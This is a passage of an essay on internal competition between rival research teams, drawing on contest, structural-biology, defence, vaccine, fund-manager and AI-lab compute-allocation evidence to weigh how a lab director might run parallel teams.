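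Based on those points alone, a challenge is worth making if it has more than a one-in-three chance of success. The challenger also benefits when a close rival loses points, so challenging the leader may be worthwhile even at lower odds. If the leader's code is sound, the challenge does the leader no harm, because a computer decides whether it succeeds. In Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm's experiment, by contrast, rivals could lower each other's scores with unfair reviews.

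TopCoder adds each successful test case to the tests it runs on everyone's code. A contestant who looks for faults out of self-interest therefore improves the checking of all the solutions, including those nobody challenged.

An AI lab could use a similar rule for safety tests. A team would earn credit for finding an input that made a rival's model behave dangerously, and the lab would then run that input on every team's model. The rule would work best for failures that a test can demonstrate. It would be less useful against a team that had skipped a long investigation, since a rival might need weeks to show that anything was wrong.

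The lab would also need to let teams report faults at any time. If a report counted only during a final review, a team that noticed a rival's mistake early would have a reason to keep quiet until then. TopCoder avoids this problem because contestants cannot see each other's code while writing their own.

Boudreau and colleagues found that contestants' scores before the challenges began were 4.7 points lower for each additional rival, almost the same drop as in final scores. Rivals finding faults in each other's work therefore does not explain why scores fall in larger groups.

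### Originality and shared solutions

More contestants add useful variety only if they try different things. Gross (2020), in *Creativity Under Fire*, used software to measure the similarity of designs in commercial logo contests. Some competition encouraged designers to try something new instead of adjusting their earlier designs, but heavy competition made them stop submitting designs.

This finding is better evidence that competition discourages people from polishing one idea for too long than that it makes teams cover more approaches between them. A designer can abandon an earlier idea and still end up with something close to a rival's. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Dasgupta and Maskin's prediction that rivals choose projects that are too similar, although it seems to.

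Sharing results also affects the variety of approaches contestants try. Boudreau and Lakhani ran a field experiment on a computational biology problem in which some contestants could see others' solutions during the contest and others worked in secret. Fewer people took part when solutions were open, and they put in less effort, but they performed better on average because they concentrated on the approaches that were working. Contestants who worked in secret tried a wider range of approaches.

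The result suggests keeping a lab's teams apart while the lab is still finding out which approaches exist, then letting them see each other's work once one approach is clearly ahead. However, the experiment involved only one problem, and the best time to start sharing probably depends on how misleading early results are.

### Racing to publish protein structures

Better evidence on corner-cutting comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They grow a crystal of the protein, record how it scatters X-rays and fit a model to the data. Journals require them to deposit the resulting structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records the dates of data collection and deposit. The archive's software measures how precise each structure is and how well it fits the data, so scientists can't improve these measures by describing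 their work more favourably.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive to study what happens when scientists fear that someone else will publish first. They counted a race when a second team had deposited a nearly identical structure before the first team's became public. This measure misses races that a team abandoned early, and it can't show what scientists believed about their rivals.

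Hill and Stein therefore relied mainly on a protein's potential, the number of citations they expected it to receive based on facts known before the work began, such as its type and how many papers already discussed it. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were over 60% more likely to be in a race, at about 10% compared with 6%. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential proteins, which took roughly 1.8 years on average. The quality of their structures was also 0.7 standard deviations lower, equivalent to the gap between a typical structure and one at the 24th percentile if quality follows a bell curve.

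The quality gap shrank by only about 10% when Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the structure, which they did because important proteins might be harder to work on. The gap also remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist. As a comparison group, they used publicly funded teams whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams had less reason to worry about publishing first, since they wrote papers about only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists.

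The two groups produced work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, but the scientists who competed to publish did worse work on important ones. Using the public teams as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortened work on important proteins by over four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. This would be an overestimate if the important proteins that university scientists chose were harder in ways that size doesn't capture.

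The most direct comparison, between structures that were in a race and those that were not, gives a weaker result. Structures in a race took about five months less, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein attribute this to their noisy measure of competition, since a scientist may hurry because of an imaginary rival or be unaware of a real one. They also compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins were only 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, yet scientists finished them about two months sooner and with quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. These effects are large for such a small increase in races, so either scientists' fear of rivals rose much more than the number of races did, or human proteins differ in some other way.

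Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that avoids these problems. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some that a rival team was probably working on it and others that probably nobody was. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, and those without one in 17. Those with a rival also planned slightly fewer checks. Their score on an index of six checks was 3.4% lower, and their plans to repeat key experiments and run additional ones were 5% to 10% lower. Among more than 8,000 researchers across a wider range of fields, most groups responded in the same direction.

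Taken at face value, the survey answers suggest that rivalry mostly made people plan to finish sooner and, to a lesser extent, take less care. But people may not do what they say in a survey, and may be reluctant to admit they would skip checks. The archive data suggest a worse tradeoff, in which work on important proteins became about 20% faster but noticeably lower in quality.

### The cost of repairing rushed work

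A rushed result may be worth having if someone can improve it later with little work. Hill and Stein give the example of a biologist who could spend a year on a good structure or six months on a poor one. If the poor one came from a bad crystal, the next scientist has to grow a new crystal and collect new data, which takes another year, so the good structure takes eighteen months of work instead of twelve.

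Later teams' best version of each structure closed about three quarters of the gap between the original's quality and the quality Hill and Stein would expect without competition. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version took 4.1. In the meantime, the original might be good enough to show what a protein does but too imprecise for designing a drug.

Hill and Stein estimated the cost by multiplying the number of repeated structures by about $120,000, the estimated cost of producing one. Their narrowest count, 18,963 repeats that improved quality, gives $2.3 billion since 1971. Counting all 54,816 repeats gives $6.6 billion. If a structure costs between $80,000 and $160,000, the estimates range from $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

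Hill and Stein call these figures conservative because they leave out the cost of delay. But they attribute every repeat they count to racing, and scientists would have repeated some structures anyway as their equipment improved. A later team may also save money by starting from the earlier structure. The estimate is a good reason to take repair costs seriously, but I would not treat even its lower end as a minimum.

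Some shortcuts in an AI lab would be easy to fix and others hard. A team that skipped a safety test can run it later, as long as the lab hasn't released the model, but a team that trained a model on badly filtered data may have to train it again.

### What the losers lose

How much people hurry should depend on how much they lose by coming second. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured that loss in 1,611 races in the Protein Data Bank between 1999 and 2017. Both teams in each race had finished their work before either structure became public, so the loser would probably have been the sole discoverer if the winner hadn't existed.

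Losing teams were 2.6% less likely to publish and nearly 20% less likely to appear in a leading journal. Their papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners'. The loser still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations, so the races were far from winner-take-all. The winners may already have been somewhat better scientists, but Hill and Stein found that the outcome of a race was hard to predict from what they knew about the teams.

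Five years after a race, scientists on losing teams were also about 6% less likely to be depositing structures. Their later work received 20% fewer citations overall, 34% fewer for novices and 16% fewer for experienced scientists. A junior researcher may therefore face a larger prize spread than a senior colleague in the same race, and have a stronger reason to hurry.

Hill and Stein then asked 822 structural biologists what they thought would happen to them.

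| | Scientists' estimate | Archive data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after they submit a paper | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

People respond to the prize spread they believe they face, and these scientists believed the citation penalty was nearly three times its actual size. In the earlier shortcut example, teams would cut no corners if they believed the prize spread was 0.7, but they would if they believed it was 2. A director could therefore reduce corner-cutting without changing the prize by telling teams what happened to the losers of earlier contests, though the teams would also put in somewhat less effort.

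Teams that had not yet deposited their own structure when a rival published took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost at the last stage. They used the time to add more structures or study what the protein did, and some built on the winner's results. Some apparent duplication can therefore become useful follow-up work if the losing team learns the result early enough to change direction.

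### Ending the race early

Some journals have tried to reduce the penalty for losing a race by considering papers even when a rival has recently published similar findings first. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* supports this idea with a simulation in which scientists' methods evolve according to what earns rewards. In the simulation, rewarding whoever published first led to smaller samples and less reliable research, and a larger reward for coming second reduced the problem.

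In the simulation, the harm was smaller when starting a study cost more, presumably because scientists then had less to gain from running many small ones. Labs with cheap experiments may therefore be at greater risk. Large rewards for negative results also led to smaller samples. A lab that wants teams to report their failures should therefore be careful about rewarding each one, or it may get many that are too poorly tested to rule anything out.

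In the field's early years, structural biologists had a more direct remedy. A team that had grown a protein crystal could announce it, and other scientists would usually leave that protein alone. Hill and Stein point out that this ended the race at a sensible point. Growing a crystal was uncertain, so it was useful to have several teams trying. Building the model afterwards was more predictable, and a second team added pressure to hurry but little extra chance of success. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained.

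A lab director can enforce such a rule more easily than a scattered community of scientists. The rule would suit a lab that runs several teams while tests are small and keeps only one for the largest runs, which the earlier calculations supported. But it would end the race too soon if methods that work on small models often fail on large ones.

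## Development programmes and companies that ran rival teams

A government agency or company that pays for rival teams can direct their work, which nobody could do with the structural biologists. Records of large programmes show how managers have done this, and company data show how people behave when they compete with their colleagues.

These projects had real stakes and lasted for years, but nobody runs a large programme twice, so when one of several approaches succeeds, we can't know what a single team would have done with the same money.

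People also write more about famous successes than about failures. Suppose that running several approaches makes no difference to success, but well-funded projects succeed 60% of the time and poorly funded ones 20%. Suppose 80% of well-funded projects run several approaches, compared with 20% of poorly funded ones. If half of all projects are well funded, 65% of the successes will have run several approaches, compared with 40% of the failures. A historian could easily conclude that parallel work helped, even though funding caused the difference.

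### Two laboratories on one contract

In the early 1960s, NASA and the US Department of Defense sometimes paid two or more laboratories to carry out the same preliminary design. This allowed Allen (1965), a researcher at MIT, to compare how different engineers worked on the same real problem. *Solving Strategies in Parallel Research and Development* analysed three pairs of projects. One pair was for a large antenna to communicate with distant spacecraft, another for a vehicle to explore the Moon, and the third for a way to transfer a signal between two beams of light.

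Allen divided the projects into 20 smaller problems that both laboratories had to solve. Every week, the lead engineer on each problem estimated the probability that the team would finally choose each approach.

In 31 cases, engineers rejected an approach that had once been their favourite. This took six or seven weeks on average, and longer if the approach had been the favourite for a long time (correlation 0.54). The strength of their preference and the number of alternatives made almost no difference.

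Allen suggested that engineers become less open to contrary information as they commit themselves to a design. He doubted that pride explained much of this, because few of the rejected approaches were very original and the engineers could take full credit for the replacement. They also had a good reason to be slow to switch, because a team that has designed a spacecraft's instruments around one power supply can't change the power supply without redesigning the instruments. The data don't show how much of the delay came from stubbornness and how much from the redesign work. In either case, a second team that has built nothing around the first approach will find it easier to try another.

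The antenna project also shows that rival teams working separately can miss each other's findings. Both laboratories eventually chose the same design for the reflector's surface. Around the twelfth week, one of them tested the design in a wind tunnel and found that the wind would twist it much more than the customer's data had suggested. That laboratory spent a long time comparing the design with another, and returned to it only when information from the Weather Bureau allowed a 20% cut in the wind requirement. The other laboratory knew less about the problem and settled on the design after brief doubts. A single owner of both laboratories could have shared the wind-tunnel result with the second team.

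Government staff rated the solutions, and for eight of the 20 problems they judged one laboratory's better than the other's.

| Average per problem | Higher-rated teams | Lower-rated teams |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches considered at the start | 2.38 | 2.63 |
| Approaches added later | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Approaches considered at one time | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Share of time spent comparing exactly two | 81% | 58% |

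The better teams usually compared two approaches at a time, and Allen thought this was because people can process only so much information at once. The direction of causation is uncertain. Teams mostly looked for new approaches when their favourite ran into trouble, so a poor first choice could have caused both the additional approaches and the worse result. Eight pairs is also a very small sample. In an earlier study of two competitions for research contracts, Allen and Marquis had found the opposite pattern: successful teams considered an average of 2.13 approaches, and unsuccessful teams 1.71.

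Even if the finding is right, it concerns how many approaches one team should compare, not how many teams a director should fund. Four teams, for example, could each compare two approaches. But the finding does support Scherer's worry about managers with too many options, because a director weighing all eight approaches at once faces the same limit as the engineers.

In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom combined studies of actual projects with a computer simulation to work out what a manager needs to know to choose between parallel and series work. They concluded that managers could collect the necessary economic data during a real project, and that ignoring the data was costly. A lab could use Allen's weekly form to record each approach's chance of success with little effort, and the form would also show the director which approaches had long been favourites.

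### The routes to an atomic bomb

The managers of the American atomic bomb project had very little of this information. Lenfle recounts that in October 1942 its director, General Leslie Groves, asked scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of fissionable material each bomb would need. They told him they were probably right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests. Earlier that year James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, had argued against dropping any of the five production methods, because "one may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

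By the spring of 1944, both main routes to a bomb were in trouble. Neither of the project's two remaining methods for enriching uranium had enriched it enough. The project could also make plutonium, but atoms in the first samples from a reactor split spontaneously at five times the rate scientists had measured before. The preferred bomb design fired one piece of material into another, like a gun. With this plutonium, it would have gone off too early and fizzled.

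Los Alamos then turned to a back-up approach. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, had kept a small group working on implosion, a design in which explosives crush a plutonium core. In July 1944, he reorganized the laboratory within two weeks to concentrate on it. He also asked Groves to shut down part of the work on the plutonium gun in a way that would let the laboratory restart it during the next month with a delay of no more than a month. Keeping that option open is close to the best strategy in Wu's model for problems of unknown difficulty, where a researcher may need to return to an approach that has failed.

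The managers rescued the uranium route by combining processes, an option that the models leave out. They had discarded thermal diffusion at the start, but the Navy had been developing it independently. Oppenheimer suggested using it to enrich uranium slightly and then feeding the product into the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a thermal diffusion plant. By April 1945, the managers had established that it was best to pass the uranium through all three processes in turn.

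Lenfle concludes that a manager running parallel approaches can add an approach, combine several, or move people between them, and that earlier writers were wrong to treat the decision as picking one winner from a fixed list. The uranium processes were easy to combine because they all produced uranium, at different levels of enrichment. An AI lab could likewise combine the smaller model with the new way of storing numbers. But if the lab had promised the whole prize to the winning team, neither team would have much reason to make its work fit the other's.

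The uranium and plutonium routes both produced a bomb by August 1945, so the project might have succeeded with only one of them. That doesn't show that the second was a waste, since it protected the project in case the first failed. We also don't know whether the project would have finished sooner if it had put all its people on uranium.

The case is also extreme. The project had almost unlimited resources, and its leaders believed that Germany might build a bomb first, so each month of delay seemed extremely dangerous. Lenfle thinks the leaders would probably have done more basic research before starting development if they had had more time. The project rarely had to take money from one approach to fund another, so a lab with a fixed supply of compute can't copy it.

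### A portfolio of vaccines

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, is a more recent example of the parallel strategy. By October 2020 the government had committed more than $10 billion to six candidates, according to its audit office, GAO. The programme deliberately chose candidates that used different technologies. Companies combined or overlapped some trial phases and began large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished. Manufacturing early risked wasting money if a vaccine failed, but it didn't endanger patients as skipping a trial would have. A lab director can often save time in the same way, by paying for work that may prove useless instead of omitting a safety test.

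Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, calculated how many vaccine candidates were worth funding, using what they knew in August 2020. In their model, a candidate succeeds only if it clears four hurdles. A vaccine against the virus has to be possible (a 90% chance), the general technology has to work (80% for established technologies and 60% for RNA, which regulators had never approved for human use), the particular version of the technology has to work (80%), and the candidate itself has to work (50% if it is in the last phase of trials). Similar candidates share the first three hurdles, so they often fail together.

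On these figures, an established candidate in final trials has a 29% chance of success and an RNA candidate a 22% chance. If a government has already funded one established candidate, adding another of the same kind raises the chance of at least one success to 43%. Adding the RNA candidate instead raises it slightly more, because the RNA candidate can succeed when the established technology fails.

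The table shows the best portfolio for the United States under different assumptions. The first row assumes that early investment brings vaccines forward by three months and that the capacity to make one course of vaccine a year costs $10. Each later row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Candidates | Cost per person | Expected benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | $170 | $923 |
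| Only half the budget | 18 | $85 | $775 |
| Vaccines arrive six months sooner | 30 | $175 | $1,407 |
| Candidates half as likely to fail individually | 25 | $124 | $1,016 |
| Capacity costs $40 | 12 | $275 | $720 |

These numbers are much larger than the three prototypes in Nelson's fighter example, mainly because each month of the pandemic cost so much. Returns still diminish quickly, since half the budget would have bought 84% of the benefit. The other half was still worth spending because it cost $85 per person and brought benefits worth $148.

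Ahuja and colleagues also report that stronger correlation within each group of similar vaccines would raise the best number of candidates from 27 to 30. This seems to conflict with the fighter example, where correlation made a second design less valuable. A government can respond to correlation by spreading its money over more groups, but the test doesn't isolate that effect because, by their figures, the same change makes a candidate that has not yet entered trials about three times as likely to succeed.

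The full portfolio would have cost about $55 billion, several times what the government had committed by October. One of the economists recalled in Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that governments everywhere reacted to such figures with "sticker shock".

The candidates did better than the model predicted. At the end of January 2021, GAO found that regulators had authorized two of the six, both RNA vaccines, and that three others were in final trials. U.S. Pharmacist's *Vaccine status three approved two closing in* reports that Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was authorized at the end of February, and that Merck, which had also received funding, dropped its two candidates in January after poor early results. In the August figures, two similar RNA candidates in final trials had only an 11% chance of both succeeding. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the world may have been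 lucky, or that they may have underestimated the candidates' chances of success or the correlation between them. The model also counted a vaccine as a success only if its maker could produce it quickly on a large scale, which several makers struggled to do.

Only in hindsight could the government have known to back just the two RNA vaccines and save the rest of the money. Australia had contracted for 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine that its developers abandoned because it caused false positives on HIV tests, and a government that had backed only that candidate would have had no vaccine.

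The economists also considered how to pay for the candidates. Suppose that building capacity costs each of two companies $100 million, and that one has an 80% chance of success and the other 20%. If the government pays only for a successful vaccine, it has to offer $500 million to attract the company with the 20% chance. If it can't tell the companies apart, it has to offer both that amount, although $125 million would have been enough for the other company. Its expected bill is then $500 million, whereas paying both companies' costs directly would take $200 million.

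Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend that buyers pay most of the cost in advance, but leave companies with some of the risk and some reward for speed. A lab director who wants a team to keep working on an approach that is unlikely to succeed has the same reason to give the team a budget rather than a chance at a prize.

### Companies that compare their units

Companies often let their units overlap for years without planning to choose between them. Birkinshaw and Lingblad's *Intrafirm Competition and Charter Evolution in the Multibusiness Firm* distinguishes two forms of overlap. In the first, units' responsibilities change often, and the overlap gives the company options in a changing environment. In the second, the boundaries between units are fairly stable, and the units coexist because they serve different parts of the market. Two AI teams working on the same technical problem are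 closer to the first form, since the lab may soon need only one of them. The framework sets out when to expect each form, but doesn't measure whether either makes companies more successful.

According to one survey, more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies evaluate units and managers by comparing them with each other. Baumann, Eggers and Stieglitz cite two studies of how such comparisons affect effort in *Regulating Organizational Search*. In a company that paid workers per unit of output, productivity rose when the workers learned their rank. Managers of 86 retail branches of a financial company worked to close the gap when their branch fell behind the others. Each study covers a single company. Workers with a simple task also have little to decide except how hard to work, while a research team has to decide what to work on as well.

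Baumann and colleagues therefore built a simulation in which every unit always works as hard as it can, and comparison affects only what the units do. The simulated company has ten units, each with a technology whose value falls by 1% per period. A unit that met its target in the last period tries to improve its technology, with smaller gains each time. A unit that missed its target looks for a new technology, which is usually useless or mediocre but occasionally excellent. The target is either the average performance of all ten units or the unit's own past performance.

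The company performed better when the units compared themselves with each other. At any time, some units are above average and keep improving a good technology while others search for a new one. The average of ten units is also less affected by luck than one unit's record, so a unit with a good technology is less likely to abandon it after a bad period.

The advantage shrinks or reverses when technologies lose their value quickly, because the leading unit still performs above average and sees no reason to change while its technology becomes obsolete. The same happens when there are very few units, resources are plentiful, or the units do very different work. Comparison also works badly when units sell competing products, but very well when their products complement each other.

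An AI lab with two teams in a fast-changing field therefore meets two of the conditions under which comparison works worst. The simulation gives the lab a reason to judge its leading team against other companies' results as well as its other team's. But the simulation assumes that a team performing below average always looks for something new, whereas Allen's engineers took weeks to give up a favourite approach.

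### Knowledge from rival teams

Yan, Venkataramani and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Inter-Team Competition*, studied competition between teams in the same organization, using data from 73 teams at high-tech engineering firms and an experiment with 162 teams. Teams that competed with many other teams were less able to acquire and use knowledge from them, and were less innovative as a result.

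The field study alone could not show that competition was the cause. Teams that already communicate badly may come to see each other as rivals, and a company may create more competition in areas where ideas are scarce. The experiment makes the causal claim more credible, although teams formed for an experiment have no long history of working together.

Competition did less harm to teams that acted as brokers, passing information between others that were not in direct contact. Yan and colleagues found that these teams benefited both by making deals and by obstructing the flow of information between others, so what helps a broker may hurt the organization. If one team in an AI lab is the only link between two others, the director might do better to put those two in direct contact, even if the broker's results are good.

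The finding supports the prediction that competing teams will share less, but the study measures innovation within each team, while parallel-path models concern the best result among all the teams. Competition could make every team slightly less innovative and still improve the best result if it led them to try more varied approaches, but the study doesn't test this.

A lab could also use rivalry for a while and then end it. Northwest Education's *Leveraging Internal Competition at Organizations* describes a theoretical study by Deb, Kuvalekar and Lipnowski of a firm that must choose between two projects by a deadline, while each team wants its own project chosen. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Business leaders guide to applying internal competition*, Deb says the best plan begins with "pure competition between teams" and a period of collaboration should always follow. The firm also must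 not reverse its decision.

That last condition conflicts with Oppenheimer's plan to keep the plutonium gun available for another month. A losing team that hopes to win its project back has a reason to want the winner to fail, but a lab that rules out going back may be stuck with an approach that doesn't work. One compromise is to move the losing team to the winning project and state in advance which test result would reopen the decision.

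### Fund managers competing for promotion

Mutual funds provide unusually detailed data on how people inside one company respond to their rank, because every fund has to report its returns. Most funds belong to a family run by one company, which decides each year which managers to promote and which funds to advertise. Advertising attracts money to a fund, and managers usually earn more when their funds are larger. A manager who is behind midway through the year can try to catch up by making riskier investments.

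Kempf and Ruenzi (2004) tested this in *Tournaments in Mutual Fund Families*, using 10,321 yearly observations of American share funds from 1993 to 2001. They ranked each fund within its family after seven months and measured how much the variability of its returns changed over the remaining five.

Across all families, rank seemed to matter little because managers in large and small families behaved in opposite ways. In families of at least 26 funds, the lowest-ranked funds raised their risk by 1.83 percentage points more than the highest-ranked ones, about a tenth of the average fund's risk. That fits the theory that competitors gamble when they are behind. In smaller families, the funds that were ahead raised their risk more, though the effect was weaker.

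Kempf and Ruenzi explain the difference by the number of rivals. A manager with dozens of rivals can't predict what each will do, but a leader with only a few can expect them to gamble and can respond by taking more risk. An AI lab with two or three teams resembles a small fund family, so its director should not assume that only the trailing team will gamble.

The study observes ranks and risk, but not the prizes. It has no direct evidence of whom each company promoted or whether managers were thinking about promotion. A fund's rank in its family is closely related to its rank among similar funds at other companies (the correlation is 0.78), which makes internal and external competition hard to separate. The estimated effect of the family rank was stable over time, but that of the external rank was not, and it contradicted earlier studies. The companies did not assign managers to large and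 small families at random, so the two groups may differ in ways other than the number of rivals. Kempf and Ruenzi suggest, for example, that large families may supervise risk less closely.

A study of fund managers by Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno, which Baumann and colleagues cite, supports the idea that internal rivalry affects behaviour separately from outside competition. Managers took more risk when they fell behind colleagues in the same company, but not necessarily when they fell behind competitors elsewhere. The researchers argue that people take internal comparisons more personally.

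None of this is misconduct, since fund managers may legally choose riskier shares, but it harms investors, who bear the risk of a gamble that mainly serves the manager's career. Users would similarly bear the risk if an AI team gambled with safety to win a promotion. *Tournaments in Mutual-Fund Families* (Kempf and Ruenzi, 2008), the published version of the study, reports that funds with a single manager changed their risk more than funds run by several people, perhaps because each person in a team gained less from winning or because colleagues restrained each other.

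## Reports from inside AI labs

AI companies don't publish how much compute each team gets, so most of what outsiders know comes from journalists who interviewed current and former employees. Former employees are over-represented among these sources, and the companies dispute parts of their accounts. A researcher who left after the company refused a request may exaggerate how much the refusal mattered, and one who then founded a company has a reason to tell investors that research is easier at the new company. Executives who defend their decisions are also trying to recruit people and raise money.

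Even if everyone is honest, listening mainly to leavers makes the problem look bigger than it is. Suppose a lab refuses compute to 100 of its 1,000 researchers, and half of those 100 leave within a year, along with 5% of the other 900. Then 50 of the 95 leavers, or 53%, had a request refused, compared with 10% of all researchers.

Most of the reported disputes were between teams that had different goals, such as a better chatbot and a better video generator, but needed the same processors. The reports are therefore better evidence about contests for a budget than about the parallel strategy, in which teams try different approaches to one goal.

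### A market for chips at Google

Until 2023 Google had two AI labs. DeepMind, in London, was run from the top down, while researchers at Google Brain chose their own projects with little supervision. According to a May 2026 Bloomberg article, reprinted in The Star as *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, Brain divided its chips by giving each researcher credits to spend in an internal market, where prices rose and fell with demand.

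Researchers could pool their credits. Anna Goldie, who used to work at Google, said that some people also used the credits of teammates who were on holiday or asleep. This sharing uses processors that would otherwise sit idle, which was one of the arguments for having several teams use the same cluster.

David Luan led engineering at OpenAI and then spent about a year leading Google's work on large language models. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he said the market made very large training runs difficult because anyone who wanted to run "a giant job" had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to work. Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher, had wanted to build a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) years before such models were common. Luan thinks Google would have beaten OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its AI chips.

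This fits the prediction that a lab should give its compute to one team for the largest runs. If the exponent a is 1.5, twenty researchers with equal shares together make progress at 22% of the rate of a single team with all the compute. The colleagues also had little reason to give up their compute, since each would lose an experiment and most of the credit for a successful run would go to someone else.

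Luan's account doesn't show that small, independent projects were a mistake. He points out that the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models, came from Google, where small groups of friends wrote papers together. Google's system could have been good at producing new ideas but bad at scaling them up, as the economic models predict. Google's leaders may also have had other reasons for not backing a huge language model at the time, such as doubts that it would repay its cost. Luan also isn't a neutral judge of the two companies, because he had promoted OpenAI's policy of concentrating on a few large bets.

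As Luan describes it, everyone in the Brain market received credits without having to outrank a colleague, so it wasn't a tournament either.

### Priority for Gemini

Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023 to catch up after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employees told Bloomberg that compute now goes mostly to high-priority projects, such as improving Google's main model, Gemini. Individual researchers still share a pool of chips, but it shrinks when Google trains a large model. Andrew Dai, a former researcher there, said that one such run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work as a result.

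The compute calculation supports the pause for a large run, but it leaves out the harm done by interrupting people. In Wu's model of problems whose difficulty is unknown, a lab benefits from being able to return to an approach it has set aside. Google formally kept that option, but it became harder to use when researchers moved on. Promising the same people their chips back on a fixed date might have kept it easier to use.

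Dai also said that researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said that some researchers at the top labs work on language models even though their real interests lie elsewhere, because of "the carrot of compute and promo" and the threat of having no chips otherwise.

This resembles Dasgupta and Maskin's prediction that rivals choose projects that are too similar, but rivalry may have little to do with it. Google wants a better Gemini, and researchers may be doing the work it will support. They also have a reason to avoid long projects if the company can take their compute away. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of losing its chips each quarter. A project that needs one quarter then has an 80% chance of finishing, while one that needs four has only a 41% chance. A researcher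 with no rivals would still prefer the shorter project unless the longer one was worth about twice as much.

A lab could separate these explanations by guaranteeing some researchers their compute for a year and seeing whether they still chose short-term questions. The Star's article reports no such test, though Dai considers such a guarantee one of the main attractions of a start-up.

Google's priorities have led some researchers to leave and pursue their approaches elsewhere. In the summer of 2025, Dai photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor its competitors could answer correctly. He concluded that he would never get enough compute at Google to work on the problem, and left to found Elorian. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the stage that adapts a model after its main training.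 He and a colleague believed that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was the next major area for progress, and they left in 2024 to found ReflectionAI.

If an idea Google refused is good, someone else may now develop it and compete with Google. But it is hard to judge Google's decisions from these two cases, because journalists are less likely to interview people whose refused ideas turned out not to work.

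Google disputes that it neglects long-term work. It told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for balancing current customers and users against long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that DeepMind's frontier research gets first priority for the company's compute, ahead of paying cloud customers. In EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), he describes the cost as "forgoing short-term revenues". His statement and the researchers' complaints can both be true, because DeepMind as a whole can have first priority while most of its researchers wait behind Gemini for compute.

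Pichai's remark also affects the argument that compute is a cheap prize for a winning team because the lab has to allocate it anyway. That argument holds only if nobody outside the lab would pay for the compute. SpaceX now earns more than half its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Its head, Elon Musk, has sidelined some internal projects and warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting processors. A lab that can rent out its chips should count the lost rent as part of the cost of the prize.

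### Researchers who leave

When Goldie was about to leave Google, the company offered her more compute to stay. She left anyway to co-found Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $335 million. She said Ricursive now has about as much compute as Google had offered her.

This fits the prediction that outside offers limit how badly a lab can treat the losers of an internal contest. But Goldie's case also suggests that if a lab gives more compute to people who threaten to leave, researchers can gain by looking for another job as well as by doing better research.

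Shazeer's departure attracted more attention. He had left Google to start a company, and in 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion for him to return. He became one of the leaders of Gemini. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) give this account in the Wall Street Journal article *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* to show how scarce compute has become.

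The timing suggests that the cut mattered but doesn't establish that it was the reason Shazeer left. In a public statement quoted in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026), he called the decision difficult, praised his colleagues at Google and didn't mention compute. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had wanted to work with Shazeer for ten years. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, some researchers who make such moves want more money, or shares in a company about to go public, but they also care about compute, influence and the freedom to use their preferred technical approach.

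In Luan's account, Google Brain had no way to take chips from twenty researchers and give them to Shazeer. After the merger, Google could reassign compute by order, and it took some from one of Shazeer's own teams. Central allocation makes large bets possible, but a researcher who loses compute may be the one the lab most wants to keep. A discouraged researcher with an offer from another company can hurt the lab more by leaving than by working less, because a competitor then gains that researcher.

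### OpenAI's list of 300 projects

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet every month or two. The research organization has about 500 people, or fewer than two per project on average. Chen said the ranking guides how OpenAI allocates compute, and that the hardest decisions involve telling people that OpenAI can't fund their project for now.

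This is a tournament with compute as the prize, but Chen and Pachocki have to judge what a project might achieve as well as what it has already produced, so a team can gain by being persuasive. Chen said that people are "very creative" in trying to make "backroom deals" for processors. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kim that the company's most intense internal conversations are about allocating compute. Both remarks fit the prediction that teams will lobby when a director controls a scarce budget, but they don't show how much time the lobbying takes or whether it changes which projects get compute.

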